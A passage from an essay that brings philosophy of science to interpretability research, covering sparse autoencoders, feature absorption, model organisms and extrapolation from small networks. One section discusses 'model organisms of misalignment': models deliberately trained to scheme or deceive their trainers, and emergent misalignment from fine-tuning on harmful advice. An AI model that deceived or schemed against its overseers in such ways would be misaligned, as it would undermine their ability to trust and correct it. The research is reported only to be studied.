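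If two features point in opposite directions, each has a D of 1/2. A researcher who has found only one of them will calculate a D of 1 and conclude that it has a dimension to itself. One who lists the same feature twice, along with its opposite, will get 1/3. In a real model the list usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, and the researcher chooses its length. Since the values of D can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, the average for 16,384 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Google's Gemma 2 2B is at most 0.14. With 65,536 directions it is at most 0.035, even though the language model is the same, so these averages depend more on the autoencoder than on Gemma.

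Interference has been a more portable concept, because researchers can measure how much two directions overlap without a complete list of features.

Superposition also created a practical problem, because standard methods for finding directions in activations can't find more directions than there are dimensions. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, of the company Conjecture, tried a simple alternative in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions instead of using Anthropic's trained network, and made some features more common than others and some correlated. Sharkey later explained that random directions in so many dimensions are spread out about as well as trained ones.

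The autoencoder's loss was the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the summed activations of its learned directions, or latents, which pushes it to use few of them at a time. The researchers half expected it to reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions. To check, they found the latent closest in direction to each true one and averaged the similarities. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. This still worked when the penalty varied nearly tenfold, and when there were up to eight times as many latents as necessary.

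Like the Lotka–Volterra equations, this was a proof of principle for a method. It also let the researchers look for signs of success that can be checked without knowing the true features. For example, two autoencoders of different sizes should learn the same features if both have found the true ones. On a small six-layer language model, however, these signs looked quite different from the toy results, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned different features. Sharkey later suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy result, and sparse autoencoders later became a standard tool for studying language models.

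The penalty makes activations too small even when the direction is exactly right. A commenter on the original post illustrated this with an autoencoder that has one latent and must reconstruct the number 2. If it outputs x, its loss is (2 − x)² + x, which is lowest at x = 1.5. The Conjecture team's tests on toy data couldn't detect this flaw because they measured only the similarity of directions.

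### Feature absorption

Researchers soon needed toy models to study the sparse autoencoder itself. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that seemed to represent words starting with S. It was active for most such words, but for "short" a different latent, specific to that word, was active instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

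To find the cause, they built a toy model with four features, whose directions were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents learned all four perfectly. The researchers then allowed feature 1 to be active only when feature 0 was, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. After this change, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 added both features' directions to the reconstruction.

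The penalty rewards this arrangement. When both features are active with a value of 1, two separate latents have activations that add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs an activation of only √2, or 1.41, to produce the same output. Averaged over all inputs, the penalty for these two features is

0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30

with separate latents, but only

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

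with absorption. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. To switch the general latent off, the autoencoder only has to subtract feature 1 when it reads feature 0, so that the latent's activation is ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

Absorption in this toy model comes from penalizing activity when one feature implies another. It isn't a failure to untangle overlapping directions, because the model has far more dimensions than features and therefore no superposition.

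Chanin and colleagues also tested the diagnosis in the language model. The "short" latent pointed only slightly in the direction a probe had found for words starting with S, about a fifth as much as the main latent did. But it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. When they first took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried the information the model was using.

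They then measured absorption across hundreds of published autoencoders and found it in every one. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. The measure counts only cases where the main latent is inactive and one other latent clearly dominates, so it probably misses some absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another position.

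According to *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the researchers first noticed the problem in Gemma and then used toys to establish a cause. In the toys they could control which features occurred together, which is hard to do in a language model. The toy work also led to a possible remedy, which was to "tie" the autoencoder so that it reads and writes each feature with the same direction. It then can't subtract feature 1 when reading feature 0 without also subtracting it when writing. Tied autoencoders seemed to solve the problem in the toy, but when the researchers trained some on Gemma 2 2B, absorption or something like it was still there. *Broken Latents* describes how they returned to the toy, gave the autoencoder fewer latents than there were features, and found that the remedy failed there too. The autoencoder in the first toy had exactly as many latents as there were features,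 which nobody can count on with a language model.

Later work supports part of the diagnosis. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that disrupting token co-occurrence patterns reduces absorption in two language models. *C²R* (2026) instead says the root cause is a penalty that treats each input separately and doesn't reward an autoencoder for using the same latents consistently. These explanations seem compatible, since features that imply one another make absorption possible and a penalty that ignores consistency rewards it.

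### Interference weights

In 2025 Anthropic researchers returned to the original superposition model and asked a different question about it. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat it as a set of very simple circuits, each of which should copy one feature to its own output and ignore the others. Multiplying out the network's weights gives the grid

U = WᵀW

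in which each entry is the effective weight from one feature to one output. A perfect copying network would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a regular pentagon, each feature instead has a weight of 1 to its own output, 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours, and −0.81 to those of the other two. The last four are interference weights. They are real connections in the network, but they are there only because the features have to share space.

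This moves the target from how a network stores features to how it connects them. The change matters for describing a model's circuits in general, because even a researcher with a perfect list of features would find many connections between them that serve no purpose. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model handles a single prompt, were largely an attempt to avoid this problem.

Olah and colleagues consider several definitions of interference. One is the difference between a weight and the value it would have in an ideal network without superposition. Another is based on how much the loss changes when the weight is removed. The two agree for an opposite pair, where the weights between the features are −1, their ideal value is 0, and removing them makes the network perfect. They disagree if superposition has shrunk a useful weight from 1 to 0.8. The weight then contains interference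 of −0.2 under the first definition but is entirely useful under the second, because removing it would increase the loss. The first definition also depends on an ideal network that is a fiction of the kind Massimi describes, whereas researchers can apply the second by removing weights from an actual network.

Olah and colleagues offer evidence that language models also have interference weights by comparing the toy model with Anthropic's earlier results on a one-layer language model. When they trained the toy model twice from different random starts, the useful weights were strongly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. The language model had shown a similar pattern.

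The researchers stopped training the toy model early because the result then looked more like the language model. They also wanted useful weights and interference weights to overlap in size, since otherwise people could ignore all the small ones. To get that overlap, they had to replace copying with a more complicated task and put 128 features into 16 dimensions. They tried to find a version that would keep the resemblance when fully trained, but could not. A toy model gives weaker support when researchers have to adjust it to get the resemblance. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

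They also used the toy to test low-compute methods for picking out the useful weights, for example by size or average effect. This is a sensible use of a toy, because a large model with 10 million features has up to 100 trillion weights between them, and checking every one is impractical. The methods looked more promising when the researchers scored them by the total usefulness of the weights they selected instead of by how many of the useful weights they found.

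### How an exploratory model can fail

If we don't judge an exploratory model by its accuracy, it's harder to say when it has failed. Gelfert proposes judging it by its fruitfulness, which scientists can often agree on. But Turing's model seemed unfruitful to most biologists for about 40 years, so anyone defending a toy model that has produced nothing could reply that it may still prove fruitful. Gelfert also concedes that nearly any rough sketch could count as a starting point for inquiry. We need standards that let us tell sooner whether a toy model has failed.

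A good test of a concept from a toy model is whether researchers can measure it in the target. They can measure absorption well, at least for spelling, where anyone can check which words start with S. Interference weights are harder to measure because it is practical to check only a small number of them in a large model. Fractional dimensionality is easy to calculate but hard to interpret without a trustworthy list of features.

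A concept should also reveal something that people would otherwise miss. Researchers often interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. For the "starts with S" latent, they would see a list of words starting with S, with no hint that "short" was missing. The concept of absorption gives them a reason to look for the missing cases and find where the information has gone. Fractional dimensionality meets this standard less well, since its striking discoveries so far are about toy networks.

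Finally, a useful concept should remain in use after people abandon the toy. Physicists gave up the ether but kept Maxwell's equations. Researchers can test for absorption without the four-feature toy, and *HiPACE* (2026) lists absorption among the tests in SAEBench, a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders themselves have long been used beyond Conjecture's artificial data. It's too early to say whether interference weights will also remain in use. Continued use is weak evidence on its own, because a field can keep using a misleading concept out of habit.

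### Features that somebody wrote down

A serious objection to all of these concepts is that the researchers decided in advance what the features of each toy model were. A method may work on these models because they contain discrete features, and whether language models also contain them is part of what researchers want to know. Conjecture's researchers recognized this. They listed the absence of consistent true features as one possible reason for their poor language-model results, and suggested that a spread of directions might represent a feature better than a single direction.

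This problem can arise even in a toy model. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used data in which each input combined one of two shapes with one of two colours. The autoencoder learned the four combinations instead of the separate shapes and colours, which the researchers at first counted as a failure. Commenters pointed out that in the first experiment, where the shape and colour always had equal strength A, every data point lay on a diagonal between a shape direction and a colour direction. Representing a point as a combination takes an activation of √2 × A, while representing it as a shape plus a colour takes a total of 2A. Nothing in the data favoured the features the researchers had intended. One of the researchers agreed that these weren't the true features, so the autoencoder had arguably succeeded.

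If researchers can be wrong about the features in data they generated themselves, they can easily be wrong about the features of a language model. Good autoencoder scores don't prove they have identified the features correctly, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar scores for trained and untrained networks.

The best reply is that the objection affects successes much more than failures. Conjecture's success shows only that a sparse autoencoder can find discrete features if they exist. In the absorption toy model, the autoencoder learned the wrong latents even with discrete features, perfectly straight directions and no overlap. This kind of penalty can therefore produce misleading latents whether or not language models have discrete features. And in Gemma, Chanin and colleagues needed only one property that people can define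 without looking inside the model and an intervention to show that the model used it, not a complete list of features.

The reply doesn't work for fractional dimensionality or interference weights, which are defined over a whole list. But exploratory research can also test the assumption itself. Feest and Devezer (2025) describe such research as taking place under conceptual openness, and researchers should keep the concept of a "feature" open. Conjecture's team proposed adding random variation to each feature's direction in the artificial data, to see whether the results would look more like those from the language model. If they did, and longer training or a larger autoencoder didn't produce the same match, researchers would have a reason to doubt that language models have features with fixed directions.

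## Small trained networks as specimens

Researchers chose the features for the toy models of superposition and absorption, but training set the weights. Nanda and colleagues likewise chose modular addition as the task, then had to find out how their network performed it. People who write down an equation usually already know what it contains. In this respect, a small trained network seems more like a fruit fly, which biologists breed in a laboratory and then dissect.

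Comparing small networks to laboratory animals affects what researchers may conclude from them. Someone who applies an equation to the world has to argue that the two share the features that matter. A biologist who has found a mechanism in flies can argue, before examining humans, that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. If small networks are like flies, researchers may be able to draw some conclusions about a frontier model before they look inside it.

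### Surprising and confounding results

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that economists can learn more from laboratory experiments than from mathematical models, partly because models can only surprise people, while experiments can also confound them. A surprising result is one that the modeller didn't foresee but can trace back to the model's assumptions. A confounding result is one that existing theory can't explain. In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin gave buyers and sellers in a classroom cards with price limits and let them bargain. The average price was lower and sales were higher than standard theory predicted, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium.

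Small networks have produced both kinds of result. Elhage and colleagues didn't expect features to form pentagons, but they could soon explain the shapes with geometry. The small number of frequencies that networks use for modular addition is closer to a confounding result. Idealized theory pointed to many more, and McCracken and colleagues could not explain the difference.

In practice, researchers can't tell from the rule for updating a network's weights which algorithm the network will learn, so they have to train it and see. This answers the objection that nothing a network does is truly confounding because its final weights follow from its starting weights, its data and the update rule. Weber (2014), in *Experimental Modeling in Biology*, discusses a similar case. Evolutionary theory can't predict which mutations will turn up in a population of yeast, so biologists have to run the experiment.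 This isn't a defect in the theory, which isn't meant to predict mutations.

Morgan's other reason is that an economic experiment contains real people making decisions, while a model contains mathematics. Following the philosopher Rom Harré, Morgan argues that inferring from a laboratory back to the world is easier when both contain the same stuff. Harré contrasts a colony of fruit flies, which is a domesticated piece of nature, with apparatus that helps to create things that never occur in the wild. Bread is an everyday example of such a thing.

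A small transformer has the same kinds of components as a large one, whereas Schelling's grid model of segregation contains no people. But some of the small transformer's behaviour may still not carry over to large ones. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network grokked only after thousands of passes through the same small set of sums. Developers don't train language models on ordinary text in anything like this way, so the shared components are little evidence that language models grok.

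Morgan also warns against over-taming, or controlling an experiment so tightly that the participants can only do what the theory predicts. Chamberlin could get his result because the buyers and sellers were free to agree on prices the theory didn't predict. In modular addition, training rewards the right answer but leaves the method open, which is why Zhong and colleagues could find the Pizza algorithm. The networks that ARC built by hand leave no such freedom, so studying them can't show what training would produce.

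Parke argues that whether experiments give stronger inferences or greater surprises than simulations depends on the case. Trained networks support this view. Training a network is a computer simulation by most people's standards, but it is also an experiment on the kind of system being studied when the question is how networks learn.

### What makes an organism a model organism

Biologists have long used frogs to study how mammals breathe. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, distinguish the representational *target* of such research from its representational *scope*. The target is the phenomenon researchers want to understand (here, breathing), and the scope is the range of organisms to which they extend their results (here, mammals).

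Ankeny and Leonelli call any organism that biologists experiment on an experimental organism. They reserve "model organism" for a small group that includes the fruit fly, the mouse, the plant thale cress and the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers extend results from these species widely, sometimes to all living things. For example, biologists identified the genes that control programmed cell death in *C. elegans* and then found corresponding genes in humans. Researchers also use these species as models of whole organisms, and try to combine what they learn about genes, development and physiology into one account.

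Work on this scale needs shared infrastructure and standardized strains, which vary as little as possible between generations and laboratories. Worm researchers get their animals from stock centres and look up results in the WormBase database, and the community expects them to contribute in return. The frog *Xenopus* is a weaker case partly because it takes nearly three years to produce a new generation, which makes genetic research very slow.

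The modular addition network meets few of these criteria. Its target is one task, and its scope beyond small networks that learn similar tasks is uncertain. It would be easy to standardize, since anyone with the code and the random starting weights can produce an almost identical copy. But teams have trained different versions, so there is no standard strain.

Some small language models do much better. *On model organisms*, a post by a researcher in Arcadia Impact's alignment team, calls Google's Gemma series the clearest case in AI of a model organism in the biologist's sense. Google trained the series normally, and researchers study it in depth, hoping to apply what they learn to other models. Many teams also use the same published sparse autoencoders for Gemma, much as worm researchers use worms from a common stock. EleutherAI's Pythia models are another example. They range from 70 million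 to 12 billion parameters, and the research group trained them on the same text in the same order so that people could compare them.

However, popularity isn't evidence that a specimen is typical. In *Model Organisms*, a review of a later book by Ankeny and Leonelli, Bolker notes that a species becomes a model only after a community decides to rely on it and in effect takes its reliability for granted. The fruit fly and *C. elegans* are both highly specialized, and their genes often differ greatly from the corresponding genes in mammals.

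Ankeny and Leonelli doubt that anyone can study non-living things in terms of development, evolutionary history or genetic make-up, even metaphorically. Networks have something like development, since researchers can save copies during training and watch a mechanism form, but an evolutionary history is harder to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) raises this as a problem for using neural networks as model organisms. It reports Hardalupas's argument that networks are better described as Krogh organisms, after the physiologist August Krogh, who held that many problems can be studied most conveniently in some particular animal. The squid, for example, has a nerve fibre large enough to make electrical measurements much easier.

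Hardalupas's argument is about networks that stand in for animals or people. The lack of shared biology doesn't matter if the target is another network. But "Krogh organism" still fits the modular addition network, which researchers chose because one process is unusually easy to see in it.

### Specimens and stand-ins

Levy and Currie argue in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that biologists justify conclusions drawn from studying flies differently from conclusions drawn from equations. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped, and predatory fish became relatively more common. Vito Volterra explained this with the predator and prey equations described earlier. The equations leave out most facts about fish but keep the fact that prey feed the growth of predators while predators slow the growth of prey. Volterra could apply them to the Adriatic because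 he knew that real fish share this feature. Levy and Currie call this reasoning by analogy.

A fly, by contrast, is a specimen of the class that biologists want to know about, and they extrapolate from it to the other members. Levy and Currie describe three ways of carrying a finding over to another organism:

1. Biologists can look for the finding directly in the other organism. The fly then serves only as a guide to what to look for.
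2. They can rely on what Levy and Currie call circumstantial evidence. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a squid's nerve fibre produces an electrical signal, they already knew that changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans, algae and the hearts of mammals. They suggested that the detailed mechanism might be the same too.
3. They can rely on common descent. If two species share an ancestor, both may have kept its mechanisms, especially basic ones that evolution rarely changes.

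Research on addition has mostly taken the first route. After small networks turned out to use circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for circles in language models and found them. These circles are weak evidence for the second route's conclusion, that language models probably share the rest of the small networks' mechanism, because the Clock and the Pizza both start from circles. Hodgkin and Huxley had better circumstantial evidence, because it came from experiments that changed the substances involved in their mechanism.

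Weber agrees with Levy and Currie about model organisms in general, but argues that organisms in some experiments do represent other things. In one experiment, a team let yeast cells settle in a tube and repeatedly kept those that sank fastest. The yeast soon evolved into snowflake-shaped clusters whose cells stayed attached after dividing. Some cells then died, which allowed pieces to break off and grow separately. The team selected for sinking because it was easy, and sinking stands in for whatever favoured many-celled bodies in the distant past, even if that was a physically different process. Levy and Currie accept that organisms can serve as theoretical models in this way.

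The toy model of superposition resembles the yeast experiment because its random numbers stand in for properties of text. The modular addition network can be either a specimen or a stand-in. Researchers treat it as a specimen when they extend a result to other small transformers that learn the same task. If they use it to explain how a language model adds 36 and 59, it stands in for a different process, and they need a key to translate the network's process into the language model's.

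Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, goes further and argues that all inferences from model organisms need such a key. This view builds on Frigg and Nguyen's DEKI account. It holds that even a fly represents other animals, and that a conclusion about them is justified only if an appropriate mapping connects their properties to the fly's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sartori thinks accuracy requires a specific key for each claim and can't be established by general background assumptions. The entry also describes a compromise by Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, who say that an organism carries the models scientists make from selected parts of it but isn't itself a model.

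The most useful part of Sartori's view for interpretability is that each claim needs its own justification. Two networks may be similar enough to support a conclusion about how they store numbers but not about how they combine them. Levy and Currie could accept this, because they also think relatedness supports some extrapolations better than others.

### What could replace common descent

Levy and Currie use the colossal squid to illustrate inference from common descent. It weighs about half a ton and lives so deep that nobody has measured the metabolism of a live one, so Rosa and Seibel estimated its metabolism from smaller relatives of several sizes. The result suggested that the squid needs far less food than other top predators in its ocean, so it probably waits for prey instead of chasing it.

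Researchers who want to learn about a frontier model from small ones are in a similar position, but networks that start from separate random weights inherit nothing from one another. What they share is a set of causes that shape what they learn: the architecture, the training objective, the data and the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the weights. This is how the two small networks compare with a large language model:

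| Shared with a large language model? | Modular addition network | Small Pythia model |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer architecture | Partly, with one layer | Yes |
| Gradual adjustment of weights to reduce errors | Yes | Yes |
| Objective of predicting text | No | Yes |
| Data from ordinary text | No | Yes |
| Later training to follow instructions | No | No |
| Size | No | No |

Biologists distinguish traits that two species inherited from a common ancestor from traits that evolved separately. Similarities between separately trained networks are more like the second kind, as when unrelated animals evolve similar bodies because they live in similar conditions. Biologists do learn from such cases. Rosa and Seibel, for example, also compared the colossal squid with fast predators from other lineages. But the inference is reliable only to the extent that the conditions match, and for a network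 these include its task and data.

The modular addition network differs from language models in its training data, which consisted only of sums modulo 113, with every number equally common. No language model is trained this way. We should therefore expect findings to carry over to language models when they depend on causes that the networks share, but not when they depend on the data. The results on addition fit this fairly well, since language models also represent numbers on circles but don't use the same frequencies.

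Shared causes also don't guarantee that two networks will learn the same mechanism. Some networks learned the Clock algorithm and others the Pizza, even though they had much more in common with each other than any toy network has with a language model.

Pythia supports stronger inferences because its members share almost everything except size. Size still matters, though, since one-layer transformers lack induction heads. Rosa and Seibel used relatives of several sizes rather than relying on one small squid. Researchers can likewise measure a feature in every member of a model family and see how it changes with size. Extending the trend to a frontier model still means going beyond the family, to a model with different data and a great deal of later training.

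Biologists also worry about how they choose their specimens. Levy and Currie cite the criticism that species that do well in laboratories tend to lack common features of life, such as complex life cycles. Interpretability researchers face the same risk, since they have good reason to choose tasks with neat mathematical solutions. Someone who has studied only networks trained on modular addition may expect a clean algorithm in a language model that actually uses a collection of rules of thumb. Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing small and large networks at the points where they are most likely to differ, as the philosopher Daniel Steel recommends for biological mechanisms.

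### Models that researchers train to misbehave

Alignment researchers use "model organism" in a different sense. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes their approach as creating misaligned models to study how misalignment occurs and whether people can remove it. Researchers at Anthropic proposed this work in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* because they saw hardly any strong evidence for the failures that worried them most, such as AI systems that deceive the people who train them.

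*On model organisms* compares many of these models to mice with a disease. In the 1910s and 1920s, researchers breeding genetically uniform mice found that females of one strain were very prone to breast tumours. Researchers now have strains that develop kidney disease, lupus or something that looks like Alzheimer's. But a mouse can have the same symptoms as a patient for different reasons. Mice in cancer research are often young and healthy, for instance, while many human patients are old and have weak immune systems.

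The post distinguishes disease models from "knockouts", which are named after mice in which biologists have disabled a gene. In AI, a knockout might be a language model that skipped one stage of training. Researchers start with that change and look for its effects, which can reveal what the missing stage normally does. To make a disease model, they start with the effect and look for some way to produce it, which need not be how the problem arises elsewhere.

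Emergent misalignment is a well-studied example. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on harmful examples from one subject also starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, including one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. Such models are quick to train. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each one took between 20 and 75 minutes on a single GPU.

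These models are far too large to count as toys, and they have a much better claim to common descent than the networks discussed so far. Each starts from the weights of an existing language model, and fine-tuning usually adds only a small set of new weights. So a single specimen can show that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour in a real language model, but not how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the training to produce it. If half of a specimen's answers were harmful, that figure would apply to that training, and we couldn't use it to estimate the rate in models that people train for other purposes.

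Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* sorts these models by purpose. Ward counts emergent misalignment as "natural" because it comes from a fairly realistic change to training. "Constructed" organisms come from methods that no developer would use, such as training a model to scheme. "Worst-case" organisms are for testing safety methods, since a method that works on a deliberately difficult model should also work on an easier real one. This inference requires good reason to think that the specimen is harder to deal with than the real model, though the two don't have to resemble each other. One commenter objected that researchers often only hope that the specimen is harder.

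Ward also suggests that researchers should trust a result more if it appears in organisms made in independent ways. The evidence on emergent misalignment may not meet this standard. Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same direction in their activations, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that all these models came from one released language model. The similarity may come from what they inherited, which would make them less independent as evidence. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives this suspicion some support, because activations from before the fine-tuning could partly predict how misaligned a model's answers would be afterwards. To rule it out, researchers would have to find corresponding directions in models from different developers. They would also have to find them in models of several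 sizes before extending the result to frontier models.

A shared direction also doesn't establish a shared mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* therefore tests individual attention heads by putting their outputs from a fine-tuned model into the original one. It distinguishes whether the same heads are involved in different versions from whether they do the same job in each.

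The mouse comparison is also useful when researchers look for a remedy. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a small set of directions from a finished model's activations eliminated the misalignment, but removing the same directions from the weight updates during training did not. A treatment that cures a specimen may therefore fail to prevent the condition, even in a model with the same ancestor.

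## The extrapolator's circle

Since most toy networks share no ancestor with large models, researchers who want to carry a mechanism over need some other reason to think that the two networks are relevantly similar. It's hard to see how they could have one without already knowing how the large model works. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Applied to networks, it has three premises:

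1. To carry a mechanism over from a toy network to a large model, researchers must know that the two are similar in the respects that matter to the mechanism.
2. To know this, they must know the mechanism in the large model.
3. If they know the mechanism in the large model, they learn nothing more about it from the toy network.

If all three are true, extrapolating from a toy network is unjustified before anyone has studied the large model and unnecessary afterwards.

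### From animals to humans

The argument comes from the debate over animal experiments. In *Causal Disanalogy I*, LaFollette and Shanks (1996) object to the standard view that animals are "causal analog models" of human biology, in which the same causes produce the same effects. They argue that different species often perform the same function through different mechanisms. Humans, rats and pigs all make the toxic compound phenol easier to excrete by attaching another chemical to it. Humans attach sulphate to about 80% of it and rats to about 45%, while pigs mostly use a different chemical. Someone who knew how pigs excrete phenol, and that humans excrete it too, could not infer the human mechanism.

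LaFollette and Shanks conclude that scientists can be confident that humans share a mechanism with an animal only after detailed work on humans, and by then they know most of what they wanted to learn from the animal. Scientists can still use animals to generate hypotheses to test in people. *Evaluating animal models* calls this division between causal and hypothetical models influential but flawed, and proposes a classification based on scientific practice instead.

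Steel named the circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) and proposed a way out. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains why Steel rejects the simplest approach, which is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it shouldn't. People who know little about either system know of few differences between them, so ignorance would make extrapolation easier to justify under this approach.

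Steel's own approach, *comparative process tracing*, denies the second premise. Researchers first work out the stages of the mechanism in the model, then compare it with the target only at the stages where important differences are most likely. Late stages are the most useful to compare, because an early difference matters only if it affects later stages. If stages B and C can affect the outcome only through stage D, researchers can find out whether differences at B and C matter by comparing the model and target at D alone.

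Steel's example is aflatoxins, which are poisons that moulds produce on crops such as peanuts. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments had not found this effect in mice. Exposure is a risk factor for cancer in humans, but nobody could ethically feed people aflatoxins to test whether they are the cause. Scientists therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage of metabolism turned the most common aflatoxin into the same product in all three. At the next stage, mice detoxified this product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the product then attached to DNA, and the affected cells had unusually many mutations of one kind. Human cells in a dish developed the same kind of mutation.

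Steel concludes that rats are a better model for humans than mice. The human cells also had more of the damaged DNA than the rats did, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in people. Trott sensibly cautions that rat cells in a dish would have made a fairer comparison.

### Objections and alternatives

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that Steel's example is itself circular. Scientists knew that humans resemble rats at each stage only because they had studied those stages in humans, so Howick et al. consider the rat studies redundant.

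This seems too quick. Howick and colleagues themselves point out that some of the human evidence came from laboratory blood samples rather than clinical outcomes. Only the rat experiments traced the whole path from poison to tumour, so scientists needed them as well as the human samples, which they used to check parts of that path.

Their objection to relying on late stages is stronger. Comparing a late stage settles the matter only if nothing bypasses it, and it's hard to rule out a bypass without knowing the target well. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which seemed to lead to sudden death. In a trial with 1,827 patients, two of these drugs set off another mechanism that nobody had suspected, and 4.5% of those who took either one died of abnormal heart rhythms or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo.

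Howick and colleagues add that mechanisms can behave differently outside the laboratory. In laboratory tests, the herb St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many steroids. But in a clinical study, it didn't lower the levels of the steroid hormones that researchers measured, presumably because the body compensated.

They accept that mechanisms sometimes help, especially as a warning. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. Doctors could have foreseen the danger, because the liver breaks down the drug and often works poorly in frail old people. Dragulinescu replies to Howick that mechanisms have their own problems of extrapolation, but combining them with population studies should still reduce the uncertainty.

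Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, treats extrapolation as reasoning by analogy that needs evidence about both the experiment and its target. In *The Methodology of Experimental Economics* (2005), Guala recommends that researchers identify specific differences that could upset a result and check them one by one, instead of trying to show that the laboratory and the world are similar in general. Sometimes people can change the target to match the experiment. Before the US government auctioned radio frequencies in 1994, economists had tested rules in laboratory auctions. The government adopted a design that resembled the one they had tested, and the results were as expected. Gao and colleagues followed a similar strategy when they built sparse language models to have simple circuits that people can trace.

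### How the circle changes for networks

The circle is a serious problem only when the target is hard to study directly. Anyone who has a language model's weights can copy the model, run it on the same text with and without a particular attention head, and record every activation. Doctors can't do anything like this with patients. This access weakens the second premise, because researchers can test one stage of a mechanism in a large model without understanding the rest.

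The third premise is also weaker for networks, because checking a proposed mechanism is much easier than finding one. Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, which gives more than 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers. Any of these pairs might work together. Someone who has found a two-head mechanism in a toy model knows what kind of pair to look for, which saves a lot of searching even if all the evidence for the final claim comes from the large model. LaFollette and Shanks allow animal studies the same role.

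Three problems still make it hard to study a large model directly. One is redundancy. If either of two attention heads can supply the right answer, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who removes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. The body's apparent compensation for St John's wort is similar.

Another problem is that an ablation shows a head's effect only on the inputs researchers test. Two mechanisms can match on those inputs and differ on others. For example, the Clock and the Pizza give different results for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

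The companies that build frontier models usually keep the weights private. Outside researchers can check for a toy model's mechanism in an open model with a few billion parameters, but they then have to extrapolate again from that model to frontier models.

### Induction heads in small models

Researchers have followed induction heads from two-layer toys to language models with billions of parameters, so one can check each stage of this extrapolation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic found the heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which studied small transformers that had attention heads but no layers of ordinary neurons. Such layers are called MLPs. When "Lovelace" has followed "Ada" once, the circuit continues the repetition in three steps:

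1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. The activations at "Lovelace" now also represent the fact that "Ada" came before it.
2. When "Ada" appears again, a head in the second layer compares it with this information at all earlier positions. The match is at "Lovelace", so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The same head copies "Lovelace" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

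Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is the use of earlier text to improve predictions without changing the model's weights. They measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a loss 0.4 lower on the 500th token means that the model typically gave that token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th.

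In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't normally form induction heads, never gained much in-context learning.

This could have been a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. Attention heads compare the current token with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier position. The researchers mixed each key with the one before it:

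k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the original key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change does the first step of the circuit automatically, so even a one-layer model can form induction heads. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and started earlier in deeper ones, as the hypothesis predicted.

They also removed individual heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. But they had no such ablations for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They graded their evidence accordingly:

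| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
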